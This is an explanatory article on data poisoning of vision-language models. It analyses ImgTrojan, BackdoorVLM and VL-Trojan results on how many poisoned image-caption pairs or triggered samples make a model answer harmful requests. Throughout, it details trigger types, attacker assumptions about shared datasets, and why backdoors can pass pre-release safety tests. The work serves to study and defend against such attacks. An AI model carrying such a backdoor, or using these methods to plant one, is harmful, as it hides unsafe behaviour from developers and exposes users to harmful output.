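# How many poisoned image–caption pairs it takes to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests

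## What does it mean to poison a model with image–caption pairs?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The attacker has access to some of the training data but not to the model itself, and relies on the developer to train on the corrupted data. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text, is open to this attack because it learns partly from images paired with captions, which developers collect by the million from public sources. Someone who adds false pairs to those sources may be able to make the trained model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. How many pairs this takes, and whether their number or their share of the data determines the outcome, depends on how a VLM learns and how researchers measure success.

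### Parts and training stages

Most open VLMs join three parts. A vision encoder, pretrained on large collections of images, turns a picture into a grid of numerical features. A projector, a small connecting network, converts those features into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's text as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA, the open model family behind much of the poisoning research, uses this design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected an existing image encoder (CLIP) to an existing language model (Vicuna) through a single matrix of weights. The design was still in use in 2025, when *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* described the same three modules in a family whose largest member has 235 billion parameters.

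Training usually has two stages. In the first, called alignment, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only the projector on 595,000 image–caption pairs. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, a VLM learns to follow instructions about images from examples that each contain an image, an instruction and an answer. Liu and colleagues trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples and kept the encoder frozen.

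A caption needs very little work to become such a triple. For the alignment stage they attached to each image a randomly chosen request to describe it briefly, and took the original caption as the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of that answer, one token after another:

P(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | image, instruction, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Only the answer tokens count towards the training objective, so whoever writes the caption decides what the model learns to produce when it sees the image. An attacker can write a caption that has nothing to do with the picture. In the alignment stage, a false caption can change only the projector, but during instruction tuning it can also change the language model. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) targeted instruction tuning in *ImgTrojan* and traced the attack's effect mainly to the language model, not the projector.

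Newer recipes train more of the model on captions. *V-GIFT* (2026) notes that in the second stage, some developers now tune the projector and the language model, as LLaVA did, while others tune everything. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) adds a middle stage that trains all three parts on 85 million image–text pairs. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the projector, then trained the whole model in three further stages totaling about 2.1 trillion tokens. Supervised tuning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning followed. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence as the general pattern, though it also mentions growing interest in adding images during the language model's own pretraining. So the language model is now trained on captions earlier and in far greater volume than in 2023, and more training comes afterward. Most poisoning experiments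 on VLMs used the older, shorter recipe.

### Where the pairs come from

Developers rarely write image–caption data themselves. The 595,000 alignment pairs for LLaVA came from CC3M, a public collection of web images with captions. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 instruction samples, which are questions and answers about existing photographs, using only the photographs' captions and object positions. The only human annotations made for this step were a handful of seed examples. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes instruction tuning on multimodal dialogues as a standard step and says that later model families also train on some synthetic instructions.

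The sets have grown quickly. Most of the attacks run on LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, trained it on 558,000 pairs for alignment and 665,000 samples for instruction tuning. *DICS* (2026) gives the tuning set's exact size as 665,298, including about 40,000 text-only conversations. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, released a tuning set of 24 million samples with 17 million images. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) combines that set with another of about 22 million, for a total of roughly 46 million before removing any overlap.

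FineVision illustrates how a false image–caption pair might get into a training set. Wiedmann and colleagues gathered more than 200 public datasets from dataset hubs, code repositories, project websites and institutional or personal cloud storage. When a source had captions, they added a request for a description to each one and left its wording unchanged. Automated steps removed corrupted files and unsafe content, and reviewers checked random samples of the output. A model also scored every question-and-answer turn for quality, but in their experiments, training on broad data produced better models than training on heavily filtered data, which is a reason to leave odd samples in.

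Tao and colleagues assume that an attacker uploads poisoned pairs to such community-shared datasets, and that the developer does not filter for maximum safety because doing so would take too much computation. This seems to describe a small project that downloads a shared dataset and trains on it fairly well. It fits less well where a model rewrites the captions first, because a false caption would have to survive the rewriting to have any effect. Qwen3-VL's developers had a specialised model write new captions for their web images, with the original text as one of its inputs, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's developers generated captions for all 85 million of their mid-training images.

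### Refusals, and two ways to lose them

A VLM learns to refuse harmful requests during training, but it may learn to refuse them reliably only in some forms. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in one test, a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests phrased as ordinary questions about an image, but only 9.7% of those that asked it to locate something in the image. Further tuning on suitable examples raised the two rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. Since tuning can add refusals, tuning on bad examples may remove them, and it can do so in two different ways.

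One is a backdoor, a behaviour implanted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be an image, pattern or phrase. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, defines the idea formally. The training set consists of clean data, which the attacker has not touched, and poisoned samples, which the attacker altered or added to change what the model learns. The developer does not know which samples are poisoned and applies the same training objective to all of them. If the attack works, the model responds normally to ordinary inputs and shows the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger is present.

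The other is a general loss of refusals, with no trigger involved. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open VLM, on face photographs paired with racially stereotyping answers, then asked it about unrelated images. A judge model scored the severity of the misbehaviour from 0 to 100. The average rose from 1.37 to 39.12 after tuning on a mixture with 10% harmful data, or about 150 of 1,500 samples. Each score is for the worst of three answers to a question and measures general misconduct, so an average of 39 does not mean that the model complied with 39% of harmful requests. The paper also reports the same 39.12 average, with the same margin of error, for a separate experiment that used only harmful data and trained fewer weights, so one of the two results may be a mistake.

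A developer's routine safety test before release has a good chance of exposing a general loss of refusals, but a backdoored model can pass it because the test does not contain the trigger.

### Count and fraction

The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned samples in the training set. The poison fraction is p = k/n, where n is the total number of samples, clean and poisoned. Both refer only to the training stage under attack; including data from earlier stages would lower p without changing k. Each poisoned sample counts once toward k, even if the model trains on it several times. LLaVA's instruction tuning made three passes over 158,000 samples, so ten poisoned samples among them would have appeared thirty times in total.

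The same count can correspond to very different fractions.

| Size of the training set (n) | Fraction (p) when k = 10 | Count (k) needed for p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 665,298 (LLaVA-1.5 tuning set) | 0.0015% | 6,653 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 24,000,000 (FineVision) | 0.00004% | 240,000 |

If success depends on the fraction of training data that is poisoned, a developer who moves from LLaVA-1.5's tuning set to one the size of FineVision forces an attacker to plant about 36 times as many pairs, even without screening any samples. An attack that needs 1% of the data would then require planting 240,000 pairs unnoticed. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, the larger set gives no such protection. Ten pairs that suffice in the small set would also suffice in the large one, where they are harder to find. A reviewer who inspects 1,000 random samples out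 of 24 million has about one chance in 2,400 of seeing any of the ten. Experiments in 2025 favoured the number over the fraction, but they tested text-only language models.

Most experiments on VLMs cannot show whether attack success depends on the poison count k or the poison fraction p, because they keep the dataset size n fixed. With n fixed, doubling k also doubles p, so a dose-response curve, which plots attack success against either quantity, has the same shape on both axes. To separate the two, researchers have to vary n as well.

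### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A judge, either a person or another model, decides which answers count by labelling each one harmful or safe. Tao and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as the judge and gave it written guidelines and worked examples. Two of them independently labelled 30 answers and agreed on all of them. ChatGPT's labels matched human judgment in 91% of a random sample, and its agreement with a second model, Llama Guard, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. This agreement is good enough to tell an ASR of 10% from one of 60%, but a gap of a few points between two attacks could come from the judge.

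The choice of test requests also affects the ASR. Tao and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least one existing method could get an unpoisoned VLM to answer it. This removes the requests that are hardest to get a model to answer and probably raises every ASR in the study, so figures from different studies are hard to compare directly. A low ASR also doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that refused every request would score zero. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) therefore reports the refusal rate on harmless requests alongside the ASR. Rong and colleagues, cited in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found that after one kind of safety tuning, a version of Qwen3-VL refused 95.0% of harmless requests in a test, up from 21.0%.

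An ASR also means little without two comparisons. One is with the same model trained the same way but without the poison, because tuning on harmless data can itself change how often a model refuses. In the *ImgTrojan* experiments, LLaVA-1.5 answered 21.6% of the harmful requests before any further tuning and 8.8% after tuning on about 9,200 clean image descriptions. The study's best-known result, a rise of 51.2 percentage points from one poisoned image, is measured from the 8.8% baseline. The rise would be almost 13 points smaller if measured from the untuned model.

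The other comparison is between the poisoned model's responses with and without the trigger. One attack in *BackdoorVLM* used a small patch on the image as its trigger and poisoned about 1% of the training data. The tuned LLaVA-1.5 answered 32.3% of harmful requests with the patch and 26.1% without it, so the trigger added only about six points. The original LLaVA-1.5, before any poisoning, had answered 35.6%, so the 32.3% is weak evidence of a working backdoor. The evidence was much stronger when a whole image served as the trigger, because the model answered 99.7% of requests with it and none without it.

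*BackdoorVLM*, however, lacks the poison-free comparison. Its "clean" model is the original model before tuning, not a copy tuned on the same data without the poison. In the whole-image case, compliance without the trigger fell from 35.6% to zero after tuning. The tuning evidently made the model more cautious on ordinary inputs, but the benchmark's main results do not show whether the clean samples or the poisoned ones caused this.

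## What did the one-image experiment find?

The claim that one image is enough comes from *ImgTrojan*, which includes the poison-free comparison that *BackdoorVLM* lacks. Tao and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2024 and published a revised version in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The effect they report from one poisoned image is probably real, but it appeared with only one of the two texts they tried, and the evidence for it seems to be a handful of test answers.

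### How the experiment worked

Tao and colleagues started from a public set of more than 10,000 images, each with a description written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. The descriptions are long, averaging 976 characters. The researchers used 9,198 of the pairs for training and 1,023 for testing. To poison the training set, they picked images at random and replaced their descriptions with a jailbreak, a text designed to stop a model from refusing requests. They did not alter the images.

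They chose the jailbreaks from highly rated examples on a public website and checked that each one worked when typed into a VLM. They used two in the main experiment. The role-reversal text tells the model to play the opposite of its usual self, and the fictional-character text asks for a detailed answer in the voice of a fictional character. Within a given training set, every poisoned image had the same jailbreak text as its caption.

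For each combination of text and dose, they tuned a copy of LLaVA-1.5, updating the language model and the projector but keeping the vision encoder frozen. According to the preprint, they paired every image with four slightly different wordings of a request to describe it, so the model saw each image four times per pass over the data. One poisoned image, counted as k = 1, therefore supplied four training examples per pass.

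The four doses were 92, 9, 5 and 1 poisoned images, or about 1%, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.011% of the training set. The dataset table in the published paper misprints these as 0.01%, 0.001%, 0.0005% and 0.0001%, because someone added percent signs to numbers that were already fractions. This makes the attack appear to work at fractions a hundred times smaller than it did. The preprint has the correct percentages.

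The trigger is the exact image the model saw in training. In the standard test, the user first asks the model to describe that image. If the poison has worked, the model outputs the jailbreak text as its description. The user then sends a harmful request in the same conversation, and ChatGPT labels the answer harmful or safe. Tao and colleagues first trained a small classifier to label the answers, but switched to ChatGPT because the classifier did barely better than chance.

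They also checked that the poisoned models still worked normally on clean images. With one image carrying the role-reversal text, the model scored 44.4 on a set of 1,000 questions about pictures, compared with 43.9 for the model tuned without poison. Its descriptions of clean images were about as close to the originals as before. A developer would have no reason to suspect anything from these scores. But neither score measures refusals, so the developer also couldn't tell from them whether the poisoned model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

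### Attack success at each dose

The table gives the ASR at each dose for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, with ChatGPT as the judge.

| Poisoned images (k) | Poison fraction (p) | ASR, role-reversal text | ASR, fictional-character text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1.0% | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| 9 | 0.098% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.054% | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.011% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 (tuned on clean data) | 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

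The headline gain of 51.2 points is 60.0% minus the 8.8% in the last row. Measured from the untuned model's 21.6%, the gain would be 38.4 points. Tao and colleagues use the untuned baseline when they report that the attack beats a plain harmful request "by a margin of up to 61.9%", which is 83.5% minus 21.6%.

It is unclear why tuning on harmless descriptions lowered the ASR so much. The model may have become more cautious. It may also have become worse at conversation, because every training example asked for a description of a picture. If a model responds to a harmful request by describing the image, a judge would label the answer safe even though the model has not refused. The tuned model's score on questions about pictures fell from 48.3 to 43.9, which fits this second explanation. If it is correct, part of the 51.2 points is there because tuning lowered the baseline for reasons unrelated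 to safety.

The fictional-character text did much worse. One poisoned image gave an ASR of zero, below the clean baseline, and only 92 images produced a clear rise. Yet when users typed the texts into the untuned model, the fictional-character text got harmful answers 69.2% of the time, against 48.6% for the role-reversal text. So an attacker could not have predicted, by typing both texts into the model, which would work as a poison. Two texts are also too few to estimate how often a randomly chosen jailbreak would work from a single image.

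Tao and colleagues compared the poison with two attacks that use an image but don't change the model's weights. In one, the image contains the jailbreak as text. In the other, an algorithm adjusts the image's pixels until the model becomes more likely to produce harmful text. These attacks had ASRs between 18.6% and 20.2% on the untuned model. The poisoned image did far better, but the comparison is a weak one because both attacks did slightly worse than simply asking, which had an ASR of 21.6%.

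### Why one pair can have an effect

A poisoned pair in this experiment teaches the model to output a jailbreak text when asked to describe a certain image. The pair itself contains no harmful request or answer. The harmful behaviour comes later, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. Once the model has output the jailbreak text as a description, it processes that text much as if the user had typed it. The attack thus needs the model to recall the text from the image and then follow it as an instruction.

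The best evidence for this account is that the ASR drops sharply without the recall turn. When the user showed the model a poisoned image and made the harmful request straight away, the ASR for the role-reversal text at 92 images fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, and the ASR for the fictional-character text fell from 28.1% to 0.4%. If the image alone turned refusals off, most of the effect should have survived. Some of it may have survived for the role-reversal text, since 20.3% is still above the cleanly tuned model's 8.8%.

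Another test supports the account. Tao and colleagues typed the jailbreaks directly into the models poisoned with 92 images and found that each image worked about as well as the text it stood for. The model poisoned with the role-reversal text gave harmful answers 81.2% of the time when they typed that text and 83.5% of the time when they used the image. For the model poisoned with the fictional-character text, the rates were 22.4% with the text and 28.1% with the image.

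Typing the text that a model had not been poisoned with was far less effective. The model poisoned with the fictional-character text gave harmful answers to the role-reversal text 14.0% of the time, and the model poisoned with the role-reversal text gave them to the fictional-character text 12.2% of the time. Both rates are far below those of the untuned model. Tuning on image descriptions seems to have made the model much less responsive to jailbreaks in general, but poisoning with the role-reversal text made it more responsive to that text than the untuned model was. The poison therefore linked an image to a text and also made the model more likely to follow that text.

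This also explains why the role-reversal text worked better from the image than when typed, reaching 60.0% or more at every dose compared with 48.6%. Tao and colleagues call the typed jailbreak an upper bound on their attack, because an image can at best reproduce the text perfectly. But the typed figure comes from the untuned model, which had never trained on the text, so it does not limit what a model trained on it could do.

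Tao and colleagues repeated the 92-image poisoning, updating only one part of the model at a time, to find where the link forms. All figures are for the test with the recall turn.

| Part updated during poisoning | ASR, role-reversal text | ASR, fictional-character text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model and projector | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| Projector only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First four layers of the language model | 44.7% | 14.3% |
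| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |

Updating the projector alone left the ASR at 22.3% for the role-reversal text, about the same as for the untuned model, which makes sense because the projector has little capacity to store a paragraph of text. Updating four layers of the language model was enough to form much of the link, whether they were at the start, middle or end. Tao and colleagues conclude that the middle and last layers matter most, but only the middle layers stand out for both texts. For the role-reversal text, the first and last layers gave almost identical results.

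The 62.7% for the fictional-character text is more than double the figure for tuning the whole model. This may be because changing fewer weights preserved more of the untuned model's tendency to follow this text, which had given 69.2% when typed. If so, the text did poorly in the main experiment more because of the side effects of caption tuning than because the pair was hard to memorise. In that case, the zeros in the dose-response table would not prove that nine images, or one, failed to implant the link.

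All of these tests used 92 poisoned images. Their results make memorisation a plausible explanation for the one-image result too, but Tao and colleagues did not repeat the layer test with only one poisoned image.

### Does the curve slope upward?

The main table suggests that more poisoned images produce more compliance, at least between 9 and 92 images. Tao and colleagues describe a general downward trend in attack success rate as the dose decreases. For the published version, they relabelled the answers with Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text. With these labels, the attack success rate for the role-reversal text tended to rise as the dose decreased.

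| Poisoned images | ChatGPT as judge | Llama Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 83.5% | 44.6% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The judges almost agree at 9 images but differ by 39 points at 92. The Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 covers all the doses and both texts together, so it doesn't show how large the gap is at the highest dose. The other check on the judge is a 91% match with human labels, which the main text attributes to ChatGPT and an appendix attributes to Llama Guard. The preprint used only ChatGPT and has the same figure, so the main text is probably right. Either way, a single figure for a random sample of answers can't show which judge was more accurate at 92 images.

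The judges also disagree about the baseline. ChatGPT labelled 21.6% of the untuned model's answers harmful, while Llama Guard labelled only 0.9% harmful. Different definitions of "harmful" might explain both gaps. ChatGPT's guidelines treated any violation of "ethical, legal, or safety standards" as harmful, so it may have counted answers that sounded rebellious or engaged with the request but contained nothing useful. A text that tells the model to act against its usual character could produce many such answers. The published rates are not enough to confirm this explanation, and someone would have to read the answers on which the two judges differ.

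The choice of judge changes the shape of the curve, but it matters less for the one-image claim. Under Llama Guard, the ASR rose from 0.9% for the untuned model to 80.0% with one poisoned image, a larger rise than under ChatGPT. The role-reversal text had a large effect at every dose under both judges. The fictional-character text had no large effect under either judge below 92 images, where the ASRs under Llama Guard were 0.0%, 4.0% and 0.0%.

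### How many answers are behind the percentages

Tao and colleagues do not state how many harmful requests they used in these tests or how many times they trained each model. The number of answers matters a lot at the lowest dose, and it can be inferred from the percentages.

The reported rates suggest five requests for each poisoned image. With one image, every rate from either judge is a multiple of 20%, as expected with five answers. Llama Guard's rates for five images, 68.0% and 4.0%, match 17 and 1 harmful answers out of 25. Its rates for nine images on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, 60.0%, 0.0%, 8.9% and 15.6%, match 27, 0, 4 and 7 out of 45. Some of ChatGPT's rates fit totals that are one lower, such as 15 out of 24 for 62.5%, as would happen if ChatGPT failed to give a usable label to one answer. Five requests per image would mean 460 answers at 92 images, too many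 to confirm from the rounded percentages.

This inference could be wrong, but if it is right, the 60.0% in the headline result means three harmful answers out of five.

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a small test leaves. Suppose that a model gives 15 harmful answers out of 25, close to the five-image result. The observed rate is r = 0.6 and the number of answers is m = 25. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

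[ r + z²/2m ± z √( r(1 − r)/m + z²/4m² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/m ), with z = 1.96.

With these numbers, the interval is (0.677 ± 0.207) / 1.154, or about 41% to 77%. A test of this size can show that the ASR is well above 8.8%, but it cannot distinguish 45% from 75%.

The next table applies the formula to the role-reversal text, using the reconstructed numbers of answers.

| Poisoned images | ChatGPT: harmful answers | 95% interval | Llama Guard: harmful answers | 95% interval |
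|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 23–88% | 4 of 5 | 38–96% |
| 5 | 15 of 24 | 43–79% | 17 of 25 | 48–83% |
| 9 | 27 of 44 | 47–74% | 27 of 45 | 45–73% |
| 92 | 384 of 460 | 80–87% | 205 of 460 | 40–49% |

Between one and nine images, the intervals overlap so much that the curve could be flat, rising or falling. The 92-image results are much more precise, but the two judges' labels suggest opposite trends. ChatGPT's interval lies above the nine-image interval, while most of Llama Guard's lies below it. More test requests would narrow the intervals but wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both judges labelled the same answers.

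Three harmful answers out of five is still some evidence that the poison worked. If the true rate were 8.8%, as for the cleanly tuned model, three or more would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. If it were 21.6%, as for the untuned model, they would occur about 7% of the time. Zero harmful answers out of five with the fictional-character text is compatible with a true ASR as high as 43%, so one image might have worked about as well with this text as 92 did.

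These calculations treat the answers as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. Every answer at a given dose appears to come from a single trained model, and every answer at the lowest dose involves the same image. Training is partly random, and some images may be easier to link to a text than others. Repeating the one-image experiment with twenty different images, and a new training run for each, would be far more informative than asking one model a hundred more questions.

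### The choice of test requests

Tao and colleagues selected their test requests using baseline attacks, which included typing the same two jailbreaks that they used as poisons. The test set therefore favours requests on which these jailbreaks are known to succeed.

The selection makes sense if the goal is to learn whether an image can stand in for a text, since there is little point in testing the image on requests where the text itself fails. But it makes the ASR a poor estimate of how often the poisoned model would answer harmful requests in general. If the filter had removed half of the original requests, and the poisoned model would have refused all of those, an ASR of 60% on the remaining requests would be 30% on the full list. The paper does not give the number removed, so readers cannot make this correction.

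Selecting the requests distorts the comparison between poisoned and unpoisoned models less, because both received selected requests. It can still exaggerate the gap between them, since including requests that no attack can unlock would lower both rates and shrink the difference.

### Results on other models

Tao and colleagues also tried the attack on two other models, but not with a single image. At matching doses, the role-reversal text worked much less well on both than on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The fictional-character text worked much better on one than on LLaVA-1.5 and slightly better on the other.

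On the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, nine poisoned images gave an ASR of 27.3% for the role-reversal text and 22.2% for the fictional-character text, while the untuned model answered 10.6% of harmful requests. Llama Guard's figures were lower, at 8.9% and 15.6%, against a baseline of zero. On the smaller model, nine images with the role-reversal text had given 61.4%. Yet typing the text directly produced harmful answers 85.7% of the time on the larger model, compared with 48.6% on the smaller one. So the larger model must have been worse at recalling the text from the image or at following it after recall. The ASR combines these two explanations, but measuring how often the model reproduced the text when asked for a description would separate them.

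On this model, the fictional-character text produced a rate of 22.2% with the recall turn and 21.4% without it. On the smaller model at 92 images, by contrast, leaving out the recall turn had almost eliminated this text's effect. Each figure is based on about 45 answers, so it is hard to know whether the larger model skipped the recall step or the two rates were similar by chance.

Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model from another family, had received additional safety training based on human feedback. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 23.1% for the role-reversal text and 30.1% for the fictional-character text, compared with 11.3% for a plain harmful request to the unpoisoned model. Without the recall turn, the figures were 8.1% and 12.4%, roughly the same as the baseline. Tao and colleagues used an even stricter selection of test requests for this model, keeping only those for which the typed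 jailbreak always worked, so the image succeeded less than a third as often as the typed text.

They suggest that the conversation format is responsible. Qwen-VL-Chat was trained on conversations with special markers that show whether the user or the model wrote each turn. A model that has learned these markers may follow a jailbreak in the user's turn but be less influenced by the same words in its own. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the extra safety training could equally explain the result.

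At least one newer model is also vulnerable to memorised-image triggers. *BackdoorVLM* tested this type of trigger again on the more recent Qwen2.5-VL-7B at about 1% poison and measured an ASR of 100.0%, using poisoned samples built from harmful instructions and a different set of test requests.

### What one image means as a dose

In many backdoor attacks, all the poisoned samples share one trigger, so each added sample reinforces the same association. In *ImgTrojan*, each poisoned image is a separate trigger. Going from one poisoned image to nine gives the model more practice in producing the jailbreak text, but it also adds eight associations to memorise. The horizontal axis of the dose-response curve therefore shows the number of triggers, and the dose per trigger is one image at every point.

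On this reading, the best support for the one-image claim comes from the tests with more poisoned images. With nine, about 27 of 44 answers were harmful, even though the model had learned each link from a single image. Results were also flat from one to nine images, as one would expect if the model memorised each pair more or less separately. If the rise at 92 images under ChatGPT is real, it could then come from the extra training on the text.

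If memorisation is the mechanism, the number of times the model trains on each poisoned image may matter more than k or p. The four wordings of the description request helped the attack in this respect, and a developer who used one wording and one pass would give the model fewer chances to learn the pair. Tao and colleagues did not vary the amount of repetition, and they kept the training set at 9,198 images. One poisoned image in LLaVA-1.5's full tuning set of 665,298 samples would be a fraction about 72 times smaller than the smallest they tried, and their data cannot show whether it would still be enough.

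The attack also has a narrow use, because someone has to have the exact image, ask the model to describe it and then make the harmful request. Ordinary users would be very unlikely to trigger it by accident, and a person who wants harmful answers could type the jailbreak instead, which already worked about half the time or more on the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model. The poison adds a way around filters that look for jailbreak texts in the user's input, which Tao and colleagues say is why they used images. A filter on the model's output could still catch the jailbreak text, because the model has to write it out in the recall turn.

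"One image is enough" fairly describes the result for one small model from 2023 with one of two texts. The experiment makes it unlikely that a VLM needs dozens of examples to link an image to a harmful instruction. It does not establish the minimum number of examples for VLMs in general, and the 60% figure is too uncertain to estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

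## How many poisoned samples do other triggers need?

Tao and colleagues needed very few poisoned samples because each of their triggers was one particular image, which the model only had to memorise. An attacker may instead want a trigger that works with any image, such as a small patch or an extra phrase in the question. The model then has to learn to detect the trigger against thousands of different backgrounds, which usually takes more examples. In published experiments, the number ranges from about two dozen to more than a thousand, depending on how easily the model can detect the trigger, what it has to do in response and which parts of the model the developer trains.

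### Jailbreaks with 200 and 1,000 poisoned samples

The best evidence on harmful requests comes from *BackdoorVLM*, which tested many triggers under the same conditions. For the jailbreak test, the researchers took 200 harmful instructions with matching images, got LLaVA-1.5 to write compliant answers, and added a trigger to either the instruction or the image. They mixed these with about 20,000 clean samples, so roughly 1% of the data was poisoned. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, updating all the weights of the language model and projector but freezing the vision encoder.

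The table shows the ASR with the trigger present and, in brackets, without it.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One word in the instruction | 99.7% (0.0%) | 100.0% (1.1%) |
| Several words in the instruction | 99.9% (0.0%) | 99.7% (1.1%) |
| A sentence added to the instruction | 99.9% (0.0%) | 100.0% (0.0%) |
| One memorised image | 99.7% (0.0%) | 100.0% (0.0%) |
| A faint picture overlaid on the whole image | 95.4% (0.0%) | 69.0% (5.6%) |
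| A faint wave pattern across the whole image | 31.0% (28.2%) | 34.6% (13.3%) |
| A small patch of noise | 32.3% (26.1%) | 37.2% (15.4%) |
| None (original model before tuning) | (35.6%) | (7.5%) |

Two hundred samples were plenty for a text trigger or a memorised image. They were nearly enough for the overlay on LLaVA but not on Qwen. The patch and the wave pattern had almost no effect on LLaVA and added only a little over 20 points each on Qwen.

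The memorised-image row differs from the one-image experiment. All 200 poisoned samples used the same image, so the result does not show the smallest dose that would work. The samples also trained the model to give harmful answers directly, without first writing out a jailbreak text.

The near-perfect scores are also hard to interpret because the benchmark scores answers by their opening words. Every compliant answer in the training data began with the same agreeable phrase and every refusal with the same apology, and the benchmark checks for those phrases. A reply that opens with the agreeable phrase but gives no useful help would count as a success. The scores for the original models are even harder to interpret, since those models were never trained to use either opening.

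According to the appendix, the training data also includes examples in which the model refuses the same kind of harmful instruction when the trigger is absent. These refusals probably explain why compliance without the trigger fell to zero in so many cases. They also change how to interpret the failed triggers, because only the trigger distinguishes the harmful requests the model is trained to answer from those it is trained to refuse. These examples would be contradictory for a model that cannot detect the patch, and it would end up answering some requests and refusing others, whether or not the patch was there. This is close to what happened on LLaVA.

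*BackdoorVLM* counts only the samples that contain the trigger. If the attacker also has to supply one refusal for each harmful instruction, the total is about 400 poisoned samples.

For LLaVA, the researchers then repeated the test of the three general image triggers with 1,000 poisoned samples, or about 5% of the data.

| Trigger | 200 samples (about 1%) | 1,000 samples (about 5%) |
|---|---|---|
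| Overlay | 95.4% (0.0%) | 96.4% (0.0%) |
| Patch | 32.3% (26.1%) | 99.7% (0.3%) |
| Wave pattern | 31.0% (28.2%) | 66.1% (16.3%) |

At 5% poisoning, the overlay and the patch are highly successful, but the wave pattern still failed on a third of harmful requests, even though the paper concludes that all the image triggers are highly successful at that rate. A separate experiment with the patch at 5% gave a success rate of 97.1% rather than 99.7%, which suggests that differences of two or three points between runs mean little. Under this recipe, a patch needs between 200 and 1,000 poisoned samples to become reliable. The researchers reported no doses in between, and they kept the amount of clean data fixed, so the results can't show whether reliability depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data.

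Some of the difference between the two doses may come from repetition. The main runs trained LLaVA for two passes over the data. In another test, the researchers kept the patch at about 1% and trained for up to five passes. Success rose quickly over the first few passes, at least for what they call text-related behaviours, which presumably include jailbreaks. Counting repeats, five passes over 200 samples amount to 1,000 poisoned examples, and two passes over 1,000 samples amount to 2,000.

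These poisons are also harder to plant than image–caption pairs. Each sample contains a harmful instruction and a harmful answer, which a filter for unsafe content might catch. To use a text trigger, the attacker must also control the instruction, and someone who supplies only images and captions can't do that. The text triggers that worked best in the benchmark are a threat mainly where developers download complete instruction datasets.

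### Triggers that change a description

Most other studies of how many poisoned samples an attack needs use a harmless target, such as making the model mention an object that isn't in the picture. These experiments show how many samples a VLM needs to learn a trigger, but not how many it needs to stop refusing harmful requests. The model has no safety training to overcome when it names the wrong object, and the attack succeeds with one wrong word instead of a full harmful answer.

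*VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports the fewest poisoned samples for a general trigger. The researchers attacked OpenFlamingo, an early open VLM, while training only the modules that connect its vision encoder to its language model. An ordinary patch is hard to learn in this setting because the frozen encoder produces almost the same features for an image with or without the patch. The researchers therefore computed a patch that the encoder represents very differently from normal image content, and combined it with a short text trigger.

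With 116 poisoned samples, or 0.5% of the tuning set, this combination made the model name the chosen object in 99.8% of tests on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. An ordinary patch reached 37.3% and an overlay 30.7%. At 0.25%, or about 58 samples, the computed patch alone reached 96.7%, while the ordinary patch fell to 0.7%. With only 23 samples, the combined trigger stayed above 80% and the ordinary triggers were close to zero.

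To use so few samples, the attacker needs to know the victim's vision encoder. A patch computed for the right encoder succeeded 99.9% of the time on the target model, while patches computed for three other encoders succeeded 1.1%, 0.7% and 64.6% of the time. With the text trigger added, these three patches succeeded at least 97.7% of the time, but an attacker who supplies only images and captions may not be able to add one. Many VLMs reuse the same few public encoders, though, so a correct guess is quite possible.

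*VL-Trojan* also used the same 116 samples in a second tuning set, where they made up 0.16% of the data instead of 0.5%. These percentages imply about 23,200 samples in the first set and 72,500 in the second. The combined trigger worked almost every time in both sets, so the ordinary triggers are better for judging the effect of dilution. The patch's success rate fell from 37.3% to 26.8%, while the overlay's rose from 30.7% to 37.2%. Cutting the fraction by two-thirds therefore had no consistent effect, but the second set also taught a different task, spotting the differences between two images, so this is only weak evidence that the count matters more than the fraction.

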